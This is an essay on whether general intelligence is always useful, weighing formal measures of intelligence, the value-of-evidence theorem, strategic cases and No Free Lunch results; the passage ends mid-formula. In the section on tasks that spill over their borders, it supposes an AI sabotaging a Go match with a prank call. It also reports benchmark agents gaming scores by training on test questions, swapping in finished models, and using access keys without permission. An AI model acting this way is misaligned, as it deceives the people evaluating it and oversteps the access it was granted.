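# Is General Intelligence Always Useful? Generality, Its Costs, and the Tasks It Serves

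## What general intelligence is, and what "always useful" could mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well on a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the learner for. Psychologists study it in people, biologists look for it in other animals, and several large companies are trying to build it into machines under the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Thermostats, chess programs and insects that feed on a single plant do well with almost none of it, although most people assume that more is better. Whether general intelligence is always useful depends partly on facts about learning, brains and software, and partly on what the words mean, since several of them are used in more than one sense.

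### Tasks, breadth and the g factor

A task is a kind of problem with its own measure of success, such as playing chess or predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) formally defines a task as having four parts: a state, a function that produces situations from that state, a function that scores each response and may send back feedback, and a function that updates the state afterwards. In chess, a board position is a situation and the whole game is the task. The score depends only on the response, however the player arrived at it.

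A system can therefore be skilled at a task without being generally intelligent. Chollet imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ-test puzzle and writes a program that does it. The program is highly skilled at that task, but it could not go on to work out a different puzzle, a tax form or a broken pump, as the engineer could. The general intelligence belongs to the engineer, and Chollet considers the program "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that hold a mathematical proof.

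Breadth is the number of different tasks a system can already do, whether or not skill at one helps with another. Chollet also describes a program that stores a huge table of game situations, each paired with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game. A system with a hundred of these tables could play a hundred games, so it would have a lot of breadth, but the tables would not prepare it for another game.

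The g factor is a statistical finding about how people differ from one another. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that results on seemingly unrelated mental tests correlate, so someone who does well on verbal problems tends to do well on spatial ones too. Statisticians extract a single factor, g, from those correlations. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no g factor, but people could still learn as many things as they do now. Chollet makes a similar point with physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws correlate, which gives a physical g factor, but this doesn't mean a very fit person can handle any physical task, such as one on the surface of Venus. The g factor can help show whether people with more of it do better at some kind of work, but it is a poor guide to how wide a range of tasks humans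 can learn to do.

### Measuring intelligence by reward and by learning

The best-known attempt to put generality into a formula comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boil dozens of definitions down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then write:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

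Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that uses the history of observations, rewards and actions to choose the next action. $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job, which returns a new observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each environment is weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

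Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter choose theirs by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this rule. A test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

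The resulting ranking can look odd. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very high reward in the chess environment. But that environment is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. The learner follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It gets a higher $\Upsilon$ than Deep Blue, though it would have no chance of beating Deep Blue at chess. So $\Upsilon$ is a bad guide for choosing a system to do one particular job. Legg and Hutter don't settle how humans would score, but they think a person might not score all that high next to some learning algorithms, because much of the brain serves the human senses. Nobody can calculate the exact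 score, since $K$ is not computable and researchers can only approximate it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them. This objection matters for usefulness because the weights can determine which system ranks higher. If most of the weight is on chess, Deep Blue ranks above the crude learner. The problems a real user faces, such as a hospital, do not occur in proportion to $2^{-K}$.

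Chollet's complaint is a different one. He thinks that measuring performance misses intelligence altogether, because enough built-in knowledge or enough training data can buy any level of skill. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into new skill. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is:

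$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

$T$ runs over the tasks in a chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value somebody places on reaching it. $C$ is one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. $P$, for priors, is the share of the solution the system contains before training. $E$, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training. $GD$, for generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. A system scores well if it reaches the required skill on tasks that differ a lot from its training, with few priors and little experience.

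Legg and Hutter's formula also gives slow learners lower scores, because they collect less reward while learning, but unlike Chollet's measure, it doesn't penalize a system for having the answers built in. Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale. He argues that intelligence always has a scope, that the only scope anyone can sensibly assess today is the set of tasks that matter to humans, and that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense.

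His paper gives a small example of the extra storage that flexibility can require. Two points on a line are labelled, −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is true. A program that kept both old points, even though they looked useless at the time, and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, but it takes significantly more space to write down.

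Since 2019, Chollet's idea has become a series of benchmarks called ARC. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency only by how many actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact. An AI system beats the benchmark if it needs no more actions than humans do, averaged over environments its developers have not seen. Counting actions allows people and machines to be compared, but it leaves out how much computing goes into each action, so a system could pass even if running it cost more than any customer would pay. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another worry about the skill-acquisition approach, that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

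Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to drop the word "intelligence" from AI evaluation. Language models that score higher on ARC puzzles, they observe, are not reliably the ones that people prefer or that do better at practical work. They would measure generality instead, as multitask performance:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

This is model $M$'s performance $f_M(t)$, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over tasks $t$ drawn from $Q$, the mix of tasks it will face. A second quantity describes how success falls off as tasks get harder, because two models can have the same average while one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

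To show that this needs no hidden trait behind the scores, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One optimizes for the average over all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds none that fits the conflicting demands. The example proves less than they want. The successful engineer knew from the start that polo would be included, so the robot has breadth but never faced a task it had not been prepared for. The disk with a hundred game tables would do well by the same measure if $Q$ consisted of those hundred games. The proposal is right, though, to make $Q$ explicit. Legg and Hutter's weights and Chollet's $\omega_T$ play the same role less visibly, and in all three cases the value of generality depends on which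 tasks come up and how often.

### Whether humans are general

In December 2025, The Decoder reported a public dispute over whether humans have general intelligence in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and only feels general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly and machines play well, because people lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

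Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the tasks it learns. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any computation, and Hassabis held that brains are approximate Turing machines, able in principle to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that humans had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

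LeCun and three co-authors replied at length in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They accept the distinction and say that humans are neither general nor universal. A real brain has finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. People feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, yet a program that plays far better is no longer hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that calling him simply good is a human-centred bias.

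The argument from the infinitesimal fraction is correct but settles very little. Consider functions that take twenty yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs, and so $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different functions. Almost all of them have no pattern, so a system has to store about a million separate answers to get one right. Humans fail at nearly all of these functions, but so do chimpanzees, Deep Blue and any machine that has to learn the function from a sample, so we can't use these failures to distinguish a general system from a narrow one.

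An agent can fail in infinitely many environments and still lose little universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Their measure gives each environment a weight, and the weights have a finite sum, so a finite list of environments can carry all but an arbitrarily small part of the total. Failing in every environment off the list would lower the agent's score by no more than that small part.

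Hassabis's defence has the opposite fault, because it counts too many systems as general. Given unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop is also a Turing machine, but a new laptop learns nothing. A system that could compute something in principle may never learn to do it. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that generality should be judged by what a system can learn with the time, memory and data it will actually have.

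Their chess example concerns how skilled humans can become at one task, whereas generality is the range of tasks they can learn. Carlsen mastered a game that played no part in human evolution, with the same kind of brain that learns to read, drive and cook. Losing to a specialist at one task is compatible with that generality, and is to be expected if being general reduces performance on individual tasks.

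Chollet's paper contains better evidence for their side. People can quickly find a near-shortest route through a small set of points on a flat map, apparently by eye. But when asked for the longest route, they do worse than if they had always moved to the farthest remaining point. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. People fail at these tasks despite doing well at closely related ones, which suggests that evolution limited human abilities to a particular range of problems.

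So failing at most computable tasks does not show that humans lack general intelligence in the sense that matters here. In this sense, one system is more generally intelligent than another if it can learn more of the tasks that somebody has reason to want done, given realistic resources. Humans can learn far more of these tasks than any other known animal, though their abilities have gaps.

Goldfeder and colleagues come close to agreeing. They recommend aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to adapt until one exceeds humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful tasks beyond that. They measure it by the speed of learning and call it most similar to Chollet's definition, though they refuse to call it general and reject human performance as the measure. Participants in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that LeCun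 expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which would meet most people's definition of AGI. They also described a reasonable position close to LeCun's, a "purely terminological complaint" that AGI is a misleading name, but distinguished it from the way LeCun tends to argue. The disagreement between the 2026 paper and its opponents over whether humans are general seems to be mostly about the word. But the paper also recommends that AI research aim at specialists, and that recommendation has to be judged on evidence about specialists.

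### Three readings of the question

The claim that general intelligence is always useful can mean at least three things:

1. General intelligence helps on every task.
2. General intelligence is the best means to every task at its price.
3. General intelligence is worth having when the mix of future tasks is unknown.

On the first reading, if two systems differ only in general intelligence, the one with more of it does better at every task. A single exception refutes this, and exceptions are easy to construct if any computable environment counts as a task. Legg and Hutter give one themselves. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player keeps each note that gets a yes, and the stranger keeps the rest. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but saying yes to that note gets the player shot. A player not intelligent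 enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Such cases have little practical importance, so a serious defender of the first reading will limit it to tasks that people or machines really meet.

The second reading includes the cost of generality, which is whatever a system gives up in accuracy, speed, energy, money or safety on one task to be able to do others. General intelligence is now compared with anything else that would do the job. A physicist may be very good at keeping a room at 20 degrees by watching a thermometer and adjusting the radiator valve, but a thermostat is still better value. General intelligence could help a little on every task and still not meet this standard on most of them.

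In the third reading, someone has to choose before the tasks are known. A generalist can be the right choice without being the best at any one task, provided it does well enough across the likely mix. Even when the tasks are unknown, the chooser needs at least a rough idea of which ones are likely, because the No Free Lunch theorems show that no method has an advantage over another if every possible task is equally probable.

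Kasparov and Deep Blue show how the third reading can be true while the second is false. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Suppose a club must choose between two equally priced players for a tournament before the organizers announce the rules. In this invented example, the specialist wins 90 percent of its games under the usual rules and none under new ones, while the generalist wins 60 percent under either. If the club knew that the usual rules would apply, it should hire the specialist, so general intelligence is not the best means to every task at its price. If the usual rules and new rules are equally likely, the specialist can expect to win 45 percent of its games and the generalist 60 percent. The generalist is the better choice whenever the chance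 of the usual rules is below two in three.

The result assumes that nobody can rework the specialist in time. Dhar and colleagues defend generality on similar grounds, arguing that narrow systems are brittle and hard to maintain once tasks start to drift. But the club's engineers might be able to adapt the machine after the announcement, so that it wins 90 percent under the new rules too. At even odds of a rule change, the specialist would then be the better hire as long as the rework cost less than the club would pay to raise its chance of winning by 60 percentage points.

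## The case that general intelligence is always useful

A defender of general intelligence does not have to show that generalists beat every specialist. It would be enough if extra ability never made its owner worse off and very often helped. The case for this has four premises:

1. An agent can ignore an ability it doesn't need, so extra ability never hurts.
2. Tasks that look different share underlying problems, so an ability that helps with one helps with others.
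3. Real tasks spill over their borders, so even a narrow task rewards wide knowledge.
4. Nobody knows all the tasks the future will bring, and a general solver can build whatever specialists they call for.

### Why free evidence cannot hurt

The first premise has a mathematical proof behind it, at least for information. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why people should base decisions on more evidence rather than less. A horse has one chance of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything a bettor knows about the race. Each number may be correct relative to its evidence, yet everyone prefers to bet on the second. The statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967, proving that someone who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*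 (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a version even earlier, in a note he never published.

Suppose a company can accept or decline a project. Accepting it pays +10 if conditions turn out good and −12 if they turn out bad, and the two are equally likely. Declining pays 0. Accepting has an expected value of −1, so without further information the best choice is to decline. If the company can first run a free test that always reveals the conditions, it will accept after a good result and decline after a bad one, which is worth 5 on average. Paying more than 5 for a test would therefore lose money on average, even if the test were perfectly accurate.

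The same example contains the proof. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the one-in-two chance of getting it.

| | Test shows good conditions | Test shows bad conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +5 | −6 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best entry in each column | +5 | 0 | +5 |

Without the test, the company has to choose a single row, and the better row is worth 0. With the test, it can choose the better entry in each column. No row can have an entry larger than the best one in its column, so no row can have a larger total than the best entries added together. In general:

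$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The $H_i$ are the possible states of the world, here good and bad conditions, and $P(H_i)$ is the probability of each. The $E_k$ are the possible results of the test, and $u_{ij}$ is the value of act $j$ in state $i$. The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. The two are equal only if one act is at least as good as any other whatever the test shows. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. If a government picks the best tax regime for each state of the country separately, total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime, because income is at least as high in every state.

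Poor evidence does not lower the company's expected payoff either. If the company's test is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the conditions, the test is worth 2.8. If it is right only 54 percent of the time, accepting the project has a negative expected value even after a good result, so the company will decline whatever the result and get 0, as before. A particular result may still mislead the company, so the guarantee applies only to the payoff it expects before seeing the result.

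Good proved this for evidence, but intelligence is closer to the ability to draw conclusions from evidence and to think of things to do. The theorem can be extended to drawing conclusions. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *The Value of Knowledge* that it holds even for someone who thinks without observing anything new. This requires only that she trust the process, meaning that if she learned she would give a claim a probability of 0.8 after thinking, she would be willing to give it 0.8 now. The ability to think of things to do needs no theorem, because someone who thinks of a new plan still has all the old ones, so the best plan available to her is at least as good as before.

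None of this guarantees a gain. A thermostat that also understood physics would work no worse, but it would not make the room any more comfortable. Even if the first premise is true, general intelligence could be useless for most tasks, so the case depends heavily on the other three.

### Problems that many tasks share

The best-known argument for the second premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says humans share 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, yet can learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Evolution cannot have given humans separate instincts for skyscrapers and special relativity, since neither existed while the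 human brain was evolving. Yudkowsky infers that all these tasks share some set of deeper problems that the human brain is better at solving, because otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that humans outdo chimpanzees at all of them. The argument concerns the gap between two species, so it does not depend on the g factor.

Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate how much tasks have in common. An ancient Greek would have seen little resemblance between captaining a ship and working at a forge, or between fighting with a spear and fighting with a sword. Someone who knew about the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps correct movements as they happen, might notice that all four rely on it. He also warns about the opposite mistake, as when some people thought a machine would need general intelligence to play Go at a superhuman level, but it didn't.

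The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that the tasks humans have taken up have a lot in common. It is weaker evidence about tasks in general, because people take up tasks that suit their brains and drop the ones that don't. Chollet found that people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest, which shows that skill at one task may not carry over to a very similar one. The comparison also overstates what an individual brain can do, because many human achievements took many people. No one person could work out from scratch how to launch a space probe. Part of the human advantage may lie in language and teaching, which let each generation start from the last one's solutions.

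If several tasks share a problem, that is a reason to solve it once and reuse the solution, but the solution need not be a general system. Accountants, navigators and engineers all need arithmetic, and a pocket calculator does it for all of them. Sharing a problem also doesn't settle whether one system should handle all the tasks, since tasks inside one system can interfere with each other.

### Tasks that spill over their borders

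AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, considered only legal moves. Yudkowsky points out that the final position on a real board depends on much more, including the computers that run the program, the prize money, and the opponent's pride and sleep. A general system with the goal of winning could learn that its opponent was human, that humans play worse when tired, and that a ringing telephone wakes them. It might then arrange a prank call in the middle of the night. To find that plan, it would have to understand people, sleep and telephones, none of which appear in the rules of Go.

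This is right as a claim about ability, because a system with more ways to win can win more often. But the person who set the task may not benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program wins 70 percent of its matches by playing Go and 90 percent if it also makes the phone call. The organizer wants to find out how well the program plays, and values a fair win at 10, a fair loss at 0 and a sabotaged match at −50, whoever wins it. A program that can only play Go is worth 7 per match to the organizer on average, while the general one, which sabotages every match, is worth −50. The general program still does better by its own measure, as the first premise implies, but Good's theorem applies only to the expected utility of the agent who chooses.

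In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked general AI agents to train small language models to do well on one test at a time, with ten hours on a single graphics processor. Some agents trained their model on the test questions. Some downloaded a model that its makers had already finished training, and some found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. These were all effective ways to raise a score, but none was part of the task the researchers intended. The researchers used another AI model to check for training on test questions and for swapped models, and gave every flagged run the untrained model's score.

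Spillover helps whoever set the task if they care about an outcome and will accept any reasonable way of reaching it. A hospital that asks for predictions of which patients will return within a month really wants fewer of them to return. A specialist model can only rank the patients by risk. A more general system might find that several high-risk patients cannot collect their medicine, and suggest delivering it. The third premise is therefore strong for tasks described too narrowly, but weak for tasks that are deliberately limited, such as games, exams and jobs with limited authority.

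### Unknown tasks, and a solver that builds specialists

Nobody can list the tasks that a person, a company or an army will face in ten years' time, so nobody can build a set of narrow systems that is sure to cover them. A sceptic might still prefer narrow systems, on the grounds that people who ask for general intelligence really want particular abilities, such as mathematical reasoning or the ability to carry out long projects. But someone would have to identify all those abilities in advance. A system with only a hundred skills may be able to learn an unforeseen task if it can extend those skills to unfamiliar problems, which a system with a thousand fixed skills cannot do.

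The chess club that had to hire a player before it knew the rules could also hire the specialist and have engineers rework it later. This option still relies on general intelligence, because the engineers are generalists who can adapt a machine to rules they have never seen before. A defender can therefore accept that specialists do most tasks best and still hold that general intelligence is always useful, because it is used to make the specialists.

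AI systems have recently started to do the engineers' part. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, used 24 public datasets to test them on predicting faults and wear in machinery, where a model has to work on a bearing, battery or engine that was not in its training data. On each task, a general AI agent received data from some of the machines and had two hours to deliver a working prediction program, which the researchers then ran on machines or operating conditions that the agent had not seen. They scored each program by the share of a simple baseline's error that it removed. The programs built by the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, removed 43 percent on average, more than twice as much as conventional software that builds such models automatically. The researchers also rebuilt 20 published methods in 30 versions on four of the datasets,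 and only 6 versions beat the best agent's own design.

To find the source of the agent's advantage, they then had agents write their designs as plans of a few hundred words, without code, and gave the plans to other agents to carry out. When the strongest agent carried out a weaker agent's plan, it did no better than the weaker agent. The strongest agent's plans were only about a point and a half better than the weaker agent's when both had to write them before seeing any data, but 6 to 13 points better when they wrote them after working with the data. The strongest agent was better mainly because it learned more from each machine's data, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

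However, nearly one in ten of the best agent's programs did worse than the baseline, and the best published method beat the agent on two of the four datasets. Small AI models that a factory could run on its own computers often failed to produce a working program.

Building a language model for one task seems to be harder. In PostTrainBench, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent across seven tests, up from 7.5 percent for the untrained models. The official versions, which large teams had trained for many uses at once, averaged 51.1 percent. So models built for a single test usually lost to general ones, though the official versions had taken far more computing to train. The agents sometimes won on narrow targets. One raised a small Google model to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions correctly, against 67 percent for Google's own version, but the same agent averaged only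 about 31 percent on that test across four small models. These figures are from March 2026, and the agents were improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 23.2 percent, while its predecessor Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had reached 17.1 percent. By June, *AutoTrainess* (2026) reported 26.94 percent for an agent with tools made for training models, compared with 23.21 percent for the same AI model without them.

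Other projects turn the same idea into a repeatable procedure. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that starts from a task description in ordinary language. It finds suitable data, sets some aside for checking, trains several versions of a small model and keeps adjusting them based on their results on the data it set aside. In *ZeroHero* (2026), researchers trained tiny models on large general models' demonstrations of tasks that combine language with a series of decisions. The tiny models had fewer than 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the large ones had up to 30 billion. Some of the tiny models had higher success rates than the large models they learned from.

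Chen and colleagues conclude that generality is moving "from the model to the modeler". This supports the fourth premise well, but it also limits what the premise can establish. In their experiment, the general agent worked for at most two hours, after which a narrow program could run on the machine for years. Such results are a reason to have general intelligence available when a new task arrives and to let something narrower do the work afterwards.

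### What the first premise takes for granted

Good's theorem is valid, so showing that extra ability can hurt requires a case where one of its assumptions fails. Applied to ability, the theorem assumes that the ability takes no resources to acquire or use, that the agent knows when to ignore it, and that nobody else reacts to it.

Almost every ability uses resources, and Good himself limited his conclusion to evidence that takes negligible resources to gather. An agent can decline a test it doesn't need, but some abilities use resources even when idle. A brain, for example, uses energy whether or not its owner has anything difficult to think about. Gathering information can also destroy the thing somebody wanted. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and lights it beforehand to check that it is dry. In *Counterexamples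 to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a reader who can find out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The information costs no money, but it spoils the novel, and the reader can't decide to forget it.

Knowing when to ignore an ability takes judgement, and the theorem assumes that this judgement is perfect. In Skyrms's account, the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. His counterexample is a prisoner who would do better not to look, because he expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

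Ahmed and Salow give a less exotic case. An unmarked clock has one hand with 60 possible positions, and a person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or a similar bet on even. Before she looks, each bet has a one-in-two chance of paying, so she should buy neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of those three are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, a glance makes the wrong bet look good, and she knows this before she looks. The case is controversial because it requires that she cannot tell exactly what her evidence is. If she could, she would work out that the hand was at 53. But an agent with a new ability may well be in her situation if it cannot check how reliable that ability is.

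### When others react

The third assumption fails more often, because it fails whenever other people adjust their behaviour to what an agent can do. The website Game Theory 101 explains that a person deciding alone can ignore unhelpful information, but a person with strategic opponents may be better off without it. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), describes cases in which being more intelligent, more skilled in debate or richer is a disadvantage. A man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat of mutual destruction will not deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it.

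In one of Schelling's cases, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this and can hold out for a high price. If the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, going above $16,000 would cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller then has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling writes that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", and here the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more.

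Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, extended the point to knowledge and tested it on people. He asked them to imagine that two parachutists had landed in different places and needed to meet, although neither liked walking. Each had a map, but they couldn't communicate. In one version, A knew where B was, B didn't know where A was, and both knew this. Most people in B's position stayed where they were, and nearly everyone in A's position accepted that they would have to walk the whole way. Schelling's sample was small and, as he put it, unscientific, but the logic doesn't depend on it, because only A could bring about the meeting and so A had to walk.

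The game of chicken shows the same effect with numbers. Ann and Bob drive towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. The table lists invented payoffs, with Ann's first.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ann drives on | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the two are equally able and choose at the same moment, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to drive on one time in ten, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.1. Suppose instead that Ann has sharper eyes and faster reactions, so she can see what Bob does and still respond in time. If Bob knows this, he will drive on, and Ann will swerve because −1 is better than −10. Her extra ability has reduced her payoff from −0.1 to −1. If her steering had jammed instead, and Bob knew it, he would have swerved and she would have got +1.

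Ann can still ignore what she sees, as the first premise requires, but by the time she sees it, ignoring it means a crash. She would do better if Bob believed beforehand that she was going to ignore it. Good's inequality fails here because it uses the same probabilities, $P(H_i)$, on both sides. In chicken, the states of the world are Bob's choices, and their probabilities depend on whether Ann can respond to them. He drives on one time in ten if she can't, and every time if she can.

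The harm can also occur in games without a first mover or a crash. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies games in which one player can pay for a chance to see the other's move before choosing. In most of the paper's games, the buyer benefits when information gets cheaper. In one, though, the opponent has a safe option and uses it more often as information gets cheaper, which leaves the buyer with less. The buyer would rather commit to not looking, but the opponent has no reason to believe a promise.

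Some institutions protect people by taking an ability away from them. Schelling's example is the secret ballot, which prevents voters from proving how they voted. A voter who could prove it could sell the vote or lose a job over it. He also defends an old English law that made it a grave offence to pay off pirates on the coast, since pirates have less reason to threaten people who cannot pay.

These cases refute the claim that extra ability never hurts, but they don't show that it usually does. In each case, the ability hurts only if the other side knows about it and can act on that knowledge. Ann's sharp eyes would do her no harm if Bob thought she was short-sighted. A defender can add that a sufficiently intelligent player would hide its strength or find a way to bind itself, as the house buyer did with his bet. But Schelling notes that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem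 as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A binding commitment also depends on laws, customs and the other side's ability to see it, and intelligence alone does not supply these.

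## What theorems say about methods meant to work on every task

Ability can backfire when other people react to it, but a learner working alone also faces limits. The best-known are the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and his colleagues proved in the 1990s. The theorems rest on an assumption about which tasks come up, and real tasks don't satisfy it. People often leave out this assumption and sum up the theorems as "no method is best at everything", which makes them seem to count against general intelligence. That summary is also weaker than what the theorems prove.

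### Two clues and a guess

Suppose a forager finds three kinds of berry, A, B and C, each either edible or poisonous, which makes eight possible cases. A friend tells the forager which of A and B are edible, and the forager has to guess about C. A learner here is any rule that turns the two known labels into a guess. The table compares a copier, which guesses that C is like B, with a contrarian, which guesses the opposite.

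| Known labels of A and B | C could be | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| edible, edible | either | edible | poisonous |
| edible, poisonous | either | poisonous | edible |
| poisonous, edible | either | edible | poisonous |
| poisonous, poisonous | either | poisonous | edible |

Each row covers two of the eight cases, and any guess is right in one of them and wrong in the other. So the copier and the contrarian are each right in exactly four cases, as is every other one of the sixteen possible rules. More evidence makes no difference. If the forager knew about 1,000 kinds of berry and had to guess about one more, every rule would still be right in half of the possible cases.

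Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this for learning in general. With yes-or-no labels and no noise, his result comes down to:

$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_{f} \text{err}_{X \setminus S}(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

$X$ is the set of inputs, such as kinds of berry, and $|X|$ is how many there are. $f$ runs over all $2^{|X|}$ ways of labelling them. $S$ is the set of inputs whose labels the learner $A$ has seen, and $\text{err}_{X \setminus S}(A, f)$ is the share of the remaining inputs that it gets wrong. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $A$. The formula leaves out the inputs already seen, because a learner that remembers them would otherwise beat one that forgets. It also counts all mistakes equally. If the guess is a number and big misses count more than small ones, a learner that guesses near the middle of the range has an advantage on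 average.

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. Researchers hide part of their data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that predicts the hidden part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert concluded that, averaged over all possible labelings, the two do equally well on unseen inputs. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he grants that no scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but points out that nobody has yet formalized the assumption that justifies cross-validation.

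A year after the learning result, Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar one for search, where the aim is to find a good candidate, such as the cheapest design for a bridge, by trying one after another. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

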